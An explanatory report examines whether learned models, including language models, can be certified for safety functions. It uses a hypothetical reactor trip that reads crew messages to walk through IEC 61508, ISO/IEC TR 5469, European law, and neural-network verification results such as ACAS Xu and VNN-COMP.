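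The row is also narrower than its title suggests. It covers software that works out how to deal with faults while the equipment is running, and the standard describes the technique in terms of rules that developers derive from the specification. The reactor's message-reading trip does not correct faults, so its owner could argue that the row does not apply. That argument would not help much, because the standard's other software requirements would still apply.

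Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, writes that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle "black box" software, whose internal structure nobody can analyse. Ordinary verification mostly works for symbolic AI, such as a program that reasons by explicit logical rules, but not for a network trained by machine learning. Statistical evaluation could in theory fill the gap, he writes, but its use for safety software is controversial. Edition 2 of IEC 61508 does not generally prohibit learned models, but it therefore gives a developer no practical way to justify one.

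### The usage levels of ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO and IEC first addressed the use of learned models in safety functions at length in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in January 2024. A technical report offers guidance and contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a product as complying with it. Ladkin writes that courts and other outsiders may still treat such a document as evidence of good practice.

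The report covers three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and as a tool for designing a safety function. It sorts them into six usage levels. The reactor examples in this table are illustrations.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, able to make its decisions automatically | A model reads the crew's messages and trips the reactor |
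| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, unable to make its decisions | A model checks the pressure sensor for signs of a fault, while a fixed program decides whether to trip |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool generates the program that compares the pressure with the limit |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decision by the function | An AI tool helps to develop a display that advises the operator |
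| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A model controls the cooling water, and its mistakes make the trip act more often |
| D | Outside the safety function, and unable to affect it because of separation | A model schedules deliveries on a computer with no connection to the trip |

Some of these boundaries depend on details of the design. A diagnostic function normally belongs to level A2, but the report notes that the evaluation can change if the diagnosis is critical to safety. For example, if the fixed program ignored the pressure reading whenever the model classified the sensor as faulty, the model could in effect prevent a trip. For level D, the designer must separate the AI and control its behaviour so well that it has no effect on the safety function, for instance by running it in a restricted software environment. The absence of a direct connection is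 not enough.

Level C also includes AI that provides extra risk reduction, as long as its failure is not critical to reaching an acceptable risk. The message-reading model belongs to level A1 if it replaces the reactor's pressure trip. It moves to level C if the owner keeps a pressure trip that meets the whole SIL 2 requirement and adds the model without counting its risk reduction in the safety analysis.

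### The technology classes, and the table that crosses them

The report's other axis divides technology into three classes, according to how far known methods can show that it has the properties safety requires. In class I, developers can build and review the technology under existing functional safety standards. In class II, those standards are not sufficient, but developers can identify additional methods that close the gap. In class III, the standards are also insufficient, and no known methods close the gap.

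A model learned from data can still be class I. If engineers fit a straight line to records of the reactor's temperature and pressure, they can inspect the line's two parameters, compare them with the chemistry and use the formula like any other engineering knowledge. The report suggests treating such models as class I. Its concerns apply to models such as neural networks, whose parameters are often too complex for anyone to understand, analyse and verify.

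A single component can also contain elements of different classes. The report's example is a neural network that runs on C++ libraries. Reviewers can examine the libraries under IEC 61508, so they belong to class I, while the deep learning model more likely belongs to class II or III. An assessor could therefore approve all the software that runs a language model and have no grounds for approving the model's behavior. The language model's class depends on its own properties and on the methods for demonstrating them.

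The report then crosses the two axes:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III | When the AI may learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2 and C | Apply the risk reduction concepts of existing standards | Apply those concepts with additional requirements suited to the usage level | No adequate properties and methods known in January 2024 | During development only |
| D | Apply the risk reduction concepts of existing standards | Same as class I | Same as class I | During development or operation |

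For class III, the table gives the same answer for levels A1 to C. If the message-reading model were in this class, the owner would gain nothing under the scheme by making it an extra trip instead of the only one, even though its failures could then do much less harm. The owner also couldn't move it to level D, because a model that can trip the reactor clearly affects what happens there. But the report calls the table an example, so the table can discourage such a design but can't forbid it.

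The limit on learning has a simpler justification, which is that a model that keeps learning in operation gradually moves away from the behaviour its developers tested. If the reactor's model learned from the shift log every night, the model running in April would be different from the one tested in March. The owner can still train a new version offline and put it through the usual modification procedure.

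### How a class II technology would be justified

For class II, the report proposes building a case in three stages: acquiring the data, deriving knowledge from them, and processing new inputs to produce outputs. At each stage, the developers choose the properties they need, identify the questions these raise, select methods for answering them and set acceptance criteria.

*Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) uses the example of a neural network that interprets images. One desirable property is verifiability, which requires developers to decide how to assess the network's performance and when verification is complete. They do this by defining a correct output and the range of inputs they will evaluate. They can then apply acceptance criteria to single pixels, whole images, sequences of images or the entire dataset.

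Developers making a similar case for the reactor might start by checking whether the training messages include reports from every shift, in every language the crew uses. They would then need to define what counts as a report of lost cooling and set a limit on how many such reports the model may miss. They would also have to show how these criteria fit an accepted principle for judging risk. ALARP, for example, requires a risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, while GAMAB, a French principle, requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces.

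Developers who follow this procedure know what kind of argument to make, but they may not be able to complete it. According to the report, the additional methods vary in effectiveness between applications and usage levels. If developers cannot find adequate methods, the technology is class III by definition.

### Objections from KAN and Ladkin

KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* assesses an early draft of the report. KAN is a German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation. André Steimers and Thomas Bömer, who wrote the article, work at IFA, the research institute of Germany's accident insurers. They valued the draft's account of AI's particular risks and ways to reduce them, but they had doubts about both axes of its classification.

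They object that the usage levels do not account for the actual risk from the system and its application. A model that decides whether to trip the reactor and one that decides whether to stop a small conveyor belt are both at level A1. The published table also omits the SIL, which a defender of the scheme could say already reflects that risk under IEC 61508. The table therefore does not show whether additional requirements that suffice for a class II model at SIL 1 would also suffice at SIL 3.

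Steimers and Bömer's criticism of the classes is harder to answer. The classes depend on whether a technology can comply with existing or future safety standards rather than on the technology's own features, although the report was written because those standards fail to address AI. They thought the draft's section on the characteristics of modern AI would be a better basis for grading. The published report does call such characteristics highly relevant to the classification, including how transparent the model is, how complex its surroundings are and how well it resists malicious inputs. But its class definitions still refer only to standards and methods.

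This has the advantage that a model can move from class III to class II when researchers develop better methods, without anyone revising the definitions. But two competent assessors may put the same model in different classes because they disagree about which methods are good enough. A developer who claims class II should expect to argue about the class before discussing test results.

Ladkin objects that the report's description of an AI system does not fit adaptive control, one of the first uses of neural networks in safety-critical systems. In the wording he quotes, apparently from a draft, an AI capability combines a model, which represents knowledge, with an algorithm, which uses that knowledge to produce, for example, a prediction. He likens the model to an oracle that the algorithm consults. The description does fit some theorem provers, in which a general reasoning program consults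 a special procedure for arithmetic.

His main examples come from NASA. In 1989, a DC-10 lost all its aerodynamic controls, and the crew had to steer with the engines. NASA later flew an MD-11, the successor to the DC-10, by engine thrust alone. The pilots used their normal controls, and a neural network translated their inputs into different amounts of thrust from the engines. The network had learned before the flight and kept adapting during it. NASA also used adaptive control in a modified F-15, so that the pilot could fly normally after the plane lost some of its control surfaces.

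An adaptive aircraft controller issues commands that move the aircraft, and this movement changes the controller's next inputs. The text Ladkin quotes treats the algorithm as ordinary software with no functional safety role of its own. But the controller contains the neural network, embodies the application's aims and can cause harm directly by giving a wrong command. Ladkin concludes that TR 5469 does not adequately address the safety of these controllers.

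The published wording resolves part of this objection. It describes a model and its parameters instead of an algorithm and a model, and the corresponding passage no longer excludes a component from its safety role. A neural controller fits this description reasonably well, since the network's structure is the model and its learned weights are the parameters. But according to a note to the report's diagram of an AI system, the diagram omits feedback loops. The scheme would also exclude NASA's controllers because they learned in flight. The table permits this only at level D, and a system that flies the aircraft cannot be at level D.

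The message-reading trip is less affected by this problem because it gives one command and the reactor then goes to its safe state. Ladkin's own proposals are more useful for it, although he says his paper does not consider language models. He calls a subject area precise if questions about it have definite answers, and vague otherwise. A model is accurate if its answers match the facts, and traceable if it can give reasoning that shows why an answer is correct or justified. A model of a vague subject can still be accurate. For example, a network may recognise abnormal medical scans well even though "abnormal" has no exact definition.

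One question that is vague in this sense is whether a message that the return line "feels a bit cool" reports lost cooling. Where a model answers queries within a larger system, Ladkin thinks the hazard analysis needs to establish which queries the system will make and whether someone can argue that the model answers them accurately. The reactor's owner would then not have to defend everything a language model can do. As Ladkin acknowledges, this leaves the hardest part open, because functional safety standards express their requirements as risk and he does not show how to convert accuracy into a risk figure.

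### What edition 3 of IEC 61508 covers

The third edition adopts the three classes under the name "software technology classes". The IEC's project record still lists Part 1 as in development after the November ballot, so edition 2 remains in force.

The fullest public statement of the new scope is in the drafts that national committees voted on between February and May 2025. According to BSI's copy of the Part 1 scope, the standard applies to class I software and, in combination with additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440, to class II software. The scope does not include class III software. A note mentions class III only to explain that the concept of a SIL can apply to the hardware that runs such software.

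An owner could therefore obtain a sound SIL assessment of the computer that runs a class III model. The assessment would cover the computer's diagnostics and how often it is likely to fail at random, but would provide no evidence that the model recognises a report of lost cooling. A supplier who advertised "SIL 2 hardware for AI" would not be claiming that the model does so.

The draft of Part 3, which covers software, is worded differently. BSI's copy lists class I as one item and classes II and III together as a second, with no condition attached. Read literally, this would bring class III software into the standard. That is unlikely to be intended, since the list would hardly need two items if all three classes were treated alike. Some words may be missing from the second item. In the foreword to the same draft, the IEC (2025) explains that the only requirements on AI are the scope section's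 references to external guidance.

The cross-references also suggest that the drafts were unfinished. For the definitions of the classes, Part 1 cites clauses 3.2.15 to 3.2.17 of Part 4, while Part 3 cites clauses 3.2.14 to 3.2.16. In the IEC's draft of Part 4, clause 3.2.17 instead defines a way of verifying the output of a software tool.

The IEC's summary of the final Part 1 confirms that the scope uses the technology classes to clarify the position of AI, but the summary does not list which classes the clause admits. The IEC's summary of Part 3 does not include AI among the changes. It mentions an annex on "data driven systems", but in IEC 61508 this term means software that engineers adapt to a particular plant with configuration data, such as a table of alarm limits, not machine learning.

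The scope matters because software developers rely on compliance instead of measuring a failure probability. According to the introductions to both drafts, developers may claim that a safety function achieves its target figure if they have met all the requirements. For class I software, those requirements are in IEC 61508. For class II, Part 1 of the draft adds the requirements of TS 22440. Class III has no recognised set of requirements, so the developer has no basis for the claim, however well the model performs in a demonstration.

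### The missing document: ISO/IEC TS 22440

AI specialists from one standards committee and functional safety specialists from the committee responsible for IEC 61508 are jointly writing TS 22440. It will be a technical specification, so unlike TR 5469, it can contain requirements. The work was still at an early stage in 2026. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, the project record for Part 3, shows that comments on a committee draft closed on 11 April 2026.

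Part 3 contains examples of application. According to BSI's description, the series covers nearly the same uses as TR 5469: AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system, and AI as a development tool. It adds the use of AI to verify safety functions. The document includes general considerations on how security threats can affect safety. It applies to all types of AI unless it specifies otherwise, with particular detail on machine learning, so generative models, which produce text, images or other content, are within its scope. The document may therefore be used for a language model, but the developers would still have to show that the model belongs to class II.

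If edition 3 appears in early 2027 with the draft's wording, developers of class II software will need TS 22440 to comply with edition 3. If TS 22440 has not been published by then, they would have to agree on provisional requirements with their assessor, and other assessors might not accept the result.

### Cars, aircraft and nuclear plants

Individual industries have been writing their own guidance. In 2022, Egawa and Mariani listed ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles and two aircraft projects among the work in progress.

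ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which it can issue faster than a full standard. It supplements ISO 26262 and addresses dangerous vehicle behaviour caused by an AI element's inadequate outputs as well as by its faults. Covering inadequate outputs is important for learned models because a network can run exactly as built and still fail to recognise a pedestrian in unusual clothing. Developers must derive safety requirements for the AI element, manage their datasets through a separate lifecycle and assemble the evidence into an assurance argument. The specification covers AI technology in series-production vehicles and does not exclude generative models, but most of its guidance suits networks with a narrow task, such as detecting objects, better than it suits a general language model.

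The aviation documents are more restrictive. SAE, an engineering society, and EUROCAE, a European body for aviation equipment standards, have been working on a joint process standard for aeronautical products that contain AI. They limited its first version to supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labeled with the correct answers, and to models that do not change in service. A general-purpose language model learns mostly by predicting ordinary text, so it falls outside that scope.

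The 2024 concept paper on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a somewhat wider scope. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning, again with models that stay fixed after approval, and leaves reinforcement learning for later. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its outputs, to make language models follow instructions. EASA published its first formal regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI in November 2025.

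The nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published a joint paper on AI in September 2024. It offers principles for developers but no rules on which kinds of model they may use, so it does not exclude generative models or provide a way to approve them. The regulators say that the caution needed depends on how serious the consequences of a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has. A model that helps staff search maintenance records would therefore need much less evidence than one that shuts down a reactor. This approach takes account of the actual risk, which Steimers and Bömer found missing from the usage levels of TR 5469.

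### What European law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, treats software as a possible safety component and lists components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. The manufacturer cannot certify such a component without involving a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. The same applies to a machine with such a system built in, but the notified body then assesses only that system.

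For example, a company might sell a camera with a neural network that stops a robot whenever a person comes within reach. The camera performs a safety function, so the company would need a notified body if the network counts as self-evolving. The wording is ambiguous about networks that are trained in the factory and don't change after delivery. A cautious manufacturer would assume the rule applies, since the reference to machine learning would otherwise cover very few products.

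The regulation also forbids self-evolving control systems from making a machine act beyond its defined task and range of movement, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Safety software must allow data on its safety-related decisions to be recorded, and the data must remain available for a year.

The law is thus more permissive about learning than TR 5469, which confines learning during operation to AI that cannot affect a safety function. But even when the law allows a component to be submitted for assessment, a notified body still needs evidence that it is safe enough to approve. The functional safety standards will offer little guidance on that decision until TS 22440 appears.

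The EU's AI Act (2024) defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. This definition covers more than the safety functions in IEC 61508, because a component can endanger people by failing even if nobody relies on it to bring equipment to a safe state, as with the model that controls the reactor's cooling water.

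The Act classifies an AI safety component as high-risk if it is part of a product that certain EU laws require to undergo an outside assessment. The Act's original list of these laws included those on machinery, lifts and pressure equipment. AI safety components are also high-risk if they are used to manage and operate road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

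The Act allows a high-risk product onto the market only if the provider manages risks, controls the quality of the training data, keeps technical documentation and logs, and enables human oversight. The system must also have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act sets no numerical failure rate and does not refer to SILs. A provider could meet its requirements with a model that misses one report in 50, if that accuracy were appropriate for the intended purpose, but the reactor's trip is allowed to fail on at most one demand in 200.

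The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, such as those in electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the listed product laws. The Machinery Regulation's requirement for outside assessment will therefore take effect more than a year and a half before the AI Act's duties for products.

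### An AI certificate is not a SIL certificate

The TÜV-Verband announced on 26 November 2026, in *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*, that Germany's TÜV inspection organisations will begin regular operation of a joint AI certification programme in 2027. These organisations also assess functional safety, but the new certificate is of a different kind. It gives a company independent evidence of which quality and safety requirements its AI system meets in a particular use. The three pilot partners are the software company Phnx Alpha, the police of Baden-Württemberg, and CoPilot Pflege.

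The programme examines an AI system in its actual use, as a functional safety assessment also should. But it assesses that system against quality and safety requirements, whereas a SIL assessment covers a whole safety function and its required failure figure. An AI system can have good documentation, reliable performance and suitable human oversight without having a safety function.

A buyer could easily miss the difference, since both certificates may carry the TÜV name. If the supplier of the message-reading model presented an AI certificate, the reactor's owner could use the underlying test records as supporting evidence, but would still need evidence of the model's systematic capability and an assessment of the complete trip against SIL 2.

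## Which learned components have come closest to certification?

An assessor of a learned model needs to know what the model will do with inputs that nobody has tested. For some small neural networks, engineers can prove this mathematically. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple arithmetic units, or nodes, whose settings come from training. For almost a decade, researchers have studied one family of small networks built as a prototype for advising unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions.

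### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that takes measurements of its own aircraft and an approaching one, and advises whether to turn. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table that needed over 2 gigabytes of memory, which is a concern for certified aircraft hardware. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) examined a possible replacement, a set of 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

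The advice depends on seven quantities: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until the aircraft are no longer separated in height, and the previous advice. The designers trained a separate network for each combination of the last two, so each network takes the other five as inputs. Each network scores five options: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees a second), and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees a second). The system chooses the option with the lowest score. Each network has 300 nodes and about 13,000 parameters.

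Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Simulation cannot rule out a wrong answer between the tested points, so Katz and colleagues wrote Reluplex, a program that searches for one. An engineer states a property as inequalities, for example that the advice is never "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. Reluplex then looks for an input that meets the condition but violates the property. If it finds one, that input is a counterexample. If it shows that none exists, the property holds for every input that meets the condition.

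The difficulty comes from the nodes, each of which passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with zero. Once we know which of the two each node does, the network reduces to linear equations, which computers solve easily. But 300 nodes allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by leaving a node undecided until the choice matters. Trying both options for about a tenth of the nodes was often enough to settle the rest.

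| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score of "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 for each | Proved for all |
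| The advice is consistent within a given region (six properties) | 1 for each | Four proved, one false, one without an answer in time |

The 35 failures in the second row were harmless. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after recommending a turn they may keep recommending a turn even if the intruder is far away. The developers accepted this behaviour, which means that the property had not expressed what they wanted. The failure in the last row was a real fault. When the aircraft were well separated in height and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the network was supposed to recommend either continuing that turn or "clear of conflict", but it could recommend something else. This contradicted the lookup table, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

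An assessor could use these proofs as evidence, but they are not a certificate for the networks. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, and the researchers monitored the rounding error but could not guarantee that it was insignificant. They also did not show that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision, which depends on how both aircraft move as well. Finally, ten properties are much less than a full specification.

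### From small networks to large ones

Researchers now compare verification programs in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight participating teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 programs and 24 sets.

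The ACAS Xu problems have become easy to solve. The 2026 competition combined the ten properties and 45 networks into 186 problems and allowed just under two minutes for each. Three programs solved all of them, proving the property in 139 cases and refuting it in 47. In 2017, the first property alone took about four and a half days of computing.

Most of the leading programs use bound propagation, which calculates a range for each node from the ranges of the nodes before it. The calculation is fast, but the ranges can be too wide. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. One node computes x₁ + x₂ and another x₁ − x₂, so each lies between −2 and 2. A third node adds them. Simple interval arithmetic gives a range from −4 to 4, but the sum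 is always 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. If the safe limit were 3, this method would fail to prove that the sum stays within it, even though it does. Better methods keep track of how the nodes depend on the inputs and, where this is not enough, divide the problem into smaller cases.

These methods now work on some much larger networks. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties of VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. But the properties are much narrower. Each requires only that the classification of one picture stay the same if certain pixels change slightly. The ACAS Xu properties cover whole classes of encounters, such as every intruder directly ahead within a range of distances and speeds.

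Even these narrow proofs often fail for networks that perform well in ordinary tests. One of the competition's image classifiers, trained specifically to be provable, labels 83.5 per cent of test pictures correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66 per cent of the pictures that a very small change to the pixels would leave the label correct. It found no answer within 1,000 seconds for another 6.6 per cent.

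Memory is another limit, because the usual programs must fit the network's parameters and the calculations about them on a single graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided the parameters between two processors and reduced peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent for wide networks without changing the results. However, when the program has to split a problem into many cases, data about individual nodes takes up most of the memory, and their method does not divide that data between the processors.

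An assessor would also have to trust the verification program. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth in a competition between such programs, and one from the winner. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. The organisers eventually want to require each program to output a proof that other software can check. The assessor could then rely on a small proof checker instead of a complicated search program.

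### Networks in the control loop

The ACAS Xu proofs cover the network's advice but not the aircraft's motion. For some very small controllers, researchers have included the machine's motion in the proof. In one set of 80 problems from 2026, a network steers a simulated four-rotor drone, and the property concerns whether the drone returns to stable flight. Two programs solved all 80 problems, proving 68 properties and refuting 12. This closes one of the gaps in the ACAS Xu work, but a second network approximates the drone's dynamics, so the proof is only as good as that approximation. The combined network has just 275 parameters.

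NASA's experiments with the modified F-15, by contrast, put a learning controller on a real aircraft. In controllers of this kind, a conventional algorithm and a neural network receive the same sensor readings, and the network's output adjusts the commands to the control surfaces. Engineers checked these controllers by Monte Carlo simulation, simulating many flights under randomly chosen conditions. Ladkin quotes Nguyen and Jacklin, who wrote in 2010 that this verifies the controller "over an exhaustive state space". A random sample can span the range of conditions, but it cannot include every one. If the network also learns in flight, its parameters become part of the state that the simulation has to sample.

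The F-15 also had a human pilot and flew over a sparsely populated part of the Mojave Desert. Ladkin points out that an aircraft in trouble may crash tens of kilometres away, so the location reduced the danger without removing the need for verification. These arrangements suited a research flight but would not support a safety function that has to work every day in a plant with people nearby.

### Assurance for learned perception

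Networks that process camera images are harder to verify than those that replace collision-avoidance tables, because nobody can define a person or a runway in terms of pixels. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) argues that proving a network correct requires a mathematical definition of correctness, and that if we could write one, we probably wouldn't need the network. ACAS Xu is a rare exception because its lookup table already contained the right answers, and the network only stored them more compactly.

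For perception, the European aviation regulator EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean therefore concentrated on the development process. In two joint reports from 2020 and 2021, they worked through a camera system that guides landings and another that detects other aircraft. Aviation's usual process is V-shaped, with developers going down from requirements to code and back up through the corresponding tests. EASA and Daedalean extended it to a W because training a network adds a second descent and ascent. Developers define the system's operating conditions and check that their data represent those conditions. They then train the network, test it on separate data, convert it for the aircraft's computer, and check that the converted version still behaves as required.

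EASA and Daedalean call this learning assurance. It corresponds to the software lifecycle of IEC 61508, but the developer mainly argues that the network will perform about as well on new images as it did on the test images, rather than showing that the code follows from the requirements. That argument depends on how well the test images represent actual use. The reports describe a method and do not approve a product.

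Some of the competition's problems show how much this depends on the operating conditions. One network recognises 96 per cent of German traffic signs. Among sign types also used in Germany, it recognises 88 per cent of Belgian signs and 82 per cent of Chinese ones. The competition asked whether this network and two similar ones would still recognise given signs after small changes to the pixels. No program proved that a network would do so in any of the 45 problems, and the winner found counterexamples for 36.

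Results were better for a simplified version of YOLO, a network that finds objects in images. In 66 of 72 cases, the winner proved that the network would still detect a given object after slight changes to the image. But the researchers had replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one, and the images were only 52 pixels wide. Such a proof also doesn't help if the network missed the object in the original image.

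A functional safety certificate for a robot cell's person-detection camera must cover the detection itself to support a claim that the robot stops for people. It would have to specify the lighting, distance and clothing for which the claim holds, and how often the camera may miss somebody.

Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment manufacturer, has submitted a case that is closer to ACAS Xu. Its networks use a few hundred sensor readings to estimate the remaining life of a mechanical component, such as a bearing, for maintenance planning. Because the inputs are physical measurements, an engineer can state some of the properties without reference to an example, such as that certain ranges of readings must lead to an estimate within a certain range. Seven programs solved all 62 problems, proving 45 properties and refuting 17.

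### Proofs about language

Language models use transformers, a type of network that is harder to verify because each part of the input can affect how the network weighs every other part. The 2026 competition included two transformers that classify small pictures, each with about 70,000 parameters. The winner proved 123 of 200 properties. Another program, ACT, reported proving all 200, but the designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so the problem set is poorly suited to exposing false claims of proof.

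In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied a related method to GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters. They believe this is the first reported end-to-end verification of a language model of this size. A language model converts each fragment of text into a list of numbers, and the researchers allowed these numbers to vary by only 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest other fragment. The verified region therefore contains no other text, not even the same message with one misspelling.

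The end-to-end results also depend partly on an estimate from samples, which the researchers doubled as a safety margin. They found no counterexample in 450 trials. For a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, the method took about 45 minutes per input and certified 41 per cent of cases. A search for counterexamples showed that the guarantee could hold in at most 91 per cent.

A useful proof for the reactor's message-reading trip would have to cover messages that the crew might actually write. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains why checking every text up to a given length cannot achieve this. A vocabulary of 50,000 fragments allows about 10⁹⁴ messages of 20 fragments, and a verifier that can only query the model would, in the worst case, have to try them all. The paper concludes that practical verification needs a set of inputs whose structure a finite description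 can capture, such as the sentences that a simple grammar permits.

Another approach is to verify only a small part of the system. In a set of competition problems called safeNLP, a language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point, and a separate network with about 4,000 parameters sorts the point into one of two classes. The sentences include medical questions and questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. The designers took a sentence, produced variants with the same meaning, and drew the smallest box that contained all their points. The verifier had to show that the small network would put every point in the box into the correct class.

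Two programs solved all 1,080 of these problems, proving 418 properties and finding counterexamples for the other 662. For the reactor, such a box might contain "cooling pump has stopped", "pump's dead" and other variants that the developers had thought of. A counterexample would not always matter in practice, because some points in the box may correspond to no sentence. Even a successful proof would not cover a technician's description of the fault if it fell outside every box, and nobody has verified the language model that turns the words into numbers.

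### What a language model has in common with these cases

The learned components with the strongest proofs produce either one of a small set of outputs or a single numerical estimate. The owner of the message-reading trip can easily do the same by allowing the model only two outputs, "trip" and "do not trip". The model would still contain everything else it had learned, but the rest of the system could ignore any other output.

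A language model's parameters can also be fixed. The ACAS Xu networks do not change after training, and the owner could likewise keep one version of the language model on the plant's own computer. This would be harder with a model that a supplier runs remotely and updates without notice.

A language model's inputs are a more serious problem. ACAS Xu uses five measurements, and slightly different measurements usually call for the same advice, so proofs about small changes are useful. In language, a single word can reverse the meaning, as in "the pump has stopped" and "the pump has not stopped", and two messages with no words in common can report the same fault. An engineer therefore cannot define a safe region simply by taking one message and allowing small changes.

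The owner could partly define the operating domain, for example by accepting messages only from the crew on shift, in one language and about one reactor. This would help in choosing test messages but would still leave far too many possible wordings for a proof. A form with a fixed list of faults would solve this problem, and an ordinary program could read it without a language model.

The owner could measure the model against right answers for only some messages. Once the owner has a rule for vague reports, experienced operators could label thousands of past messages by whether they report lost cooling, and the owner could count the model's mistakes. Those labels would not cover new messages, whereas the ACAS Xu table gave the developers a reference across the whole range of encounters. For a new message, the owner would have to rely on test results and the quality of the development process.

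## Can a language model meet the requirements for safety software?

Nobody can prove that the message-reading trip handles every wording, so its owner would have to justify it the way developers justify most safety software, by meeting the requirements of IEC 61508. An annex to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of the technical report TR 5469 comments row by row on how the techniques in the standard's tables apply to AI. The annex separates the software that runs a model, such as the libraries that do its arithmetic, from the trained model.

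| Technique in IEC 61508 | Software that runs the model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Coding standards | Applicable | Very difficult |
| Coverage of statements and branches | Applicable | Measurable but less informative, and the range of inputs is hard to cover |
| Limits on size and complexity | Applicable | Needs other measures, such as the number of nodes, connections or layers |
| Formal proof | Possible for portions of the code | Hardly possible for the whole application |
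| Functional tests | Applicable | Applicable |

Most of the other rows list the technique as applicable. But the annex covers only class I elements, which existing standards can already handle, so its favourable comments are of little use for a language model. TR 5469 describes the difficulties in its chapters on the properties of AI systems and on verification.

### A complete specification

TR 5469 gives the example of a network that must detect all pedestrians on the road. Developers can state this goal in one line, but they cannot list everyone it covers and may forget people in wheelchairs. Their choice of training examples largely replaces detailed requirements. The network therefore learns to count wheelchair users as pedestrians only if the training pictures include them, and reviewers cannot find that rule written down.

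Standards for sensors that detect people avoid part of this problem by specifying measurements. Whatever technology the sensor uses, a certain number of its pixels or samples must give the distance to within a stated tolerance. Such a requirement works because distance is a physical quantity. The reactor's owner can restrict the messages and the model's outputs, but whether a message reports lost cooling depends on its meaning, which no instrument measures.

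A labelling procedure could partly replace the missing definition. In one of TR 5469's examples, two people independently mark the lane boundaries in each training image, and a third person marks a random 10 per cent of the images. Two operators at the reactor could label each past message in the same way. If they disagreed, the owner could count the message as a report of lost cooling, so that the model must trip the reactor in response. The rate of disagreement would also show how vague the task is.

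The task of reading free text cannot be completely specified, because no finite rule covers every way of describing a fault. The best reply is that an operator who reads the shift log has no complete specification either, and safety analysts still give operators some credit. But they base that credit on how often people make mistakes, so the comparison supports a statistical case for the model and does not help it meet the software requirements.

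### Reviewable structure, and what interpretability can show

A reviewer can point to the line of code in the pressure trip that compares the reading with the limit, but a language model has no such line for detecting lost cooling. Developers of ordinary safety software also try to keep their precautions separate so that testers can check each one. According to TR 5469, this fails for trained models because examples added to correct one weakness can affect behaviour elsewhere. For example, if the owner trains the model on more messages about emergency drills to prevent false trips, the model might also fail to trip on a real report that mentions a drill.

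Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal calculations. One technique produces a heat map of the nodes that contributed most to a decision, and related techniques identify the parts of the input that influenced it. An inspector might find that the model trips mainly in response to the word "urgent", or to messages from one particular shift leader. Ordinary tests could miss this fault if the test messages that should cause a trip also happened to contain that word or come from that person.

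Interpretability is therefore more useful for finding faults than for showing that a model is safe. TR 5469 warns that an explanation taken from a network's middle layers cannot by itself show that the network behaves safely, since unexplained processing in other layers may invalidate the explanation. Only a complete explanation would be enough, and developers could then, in theory, treat the model as class I.

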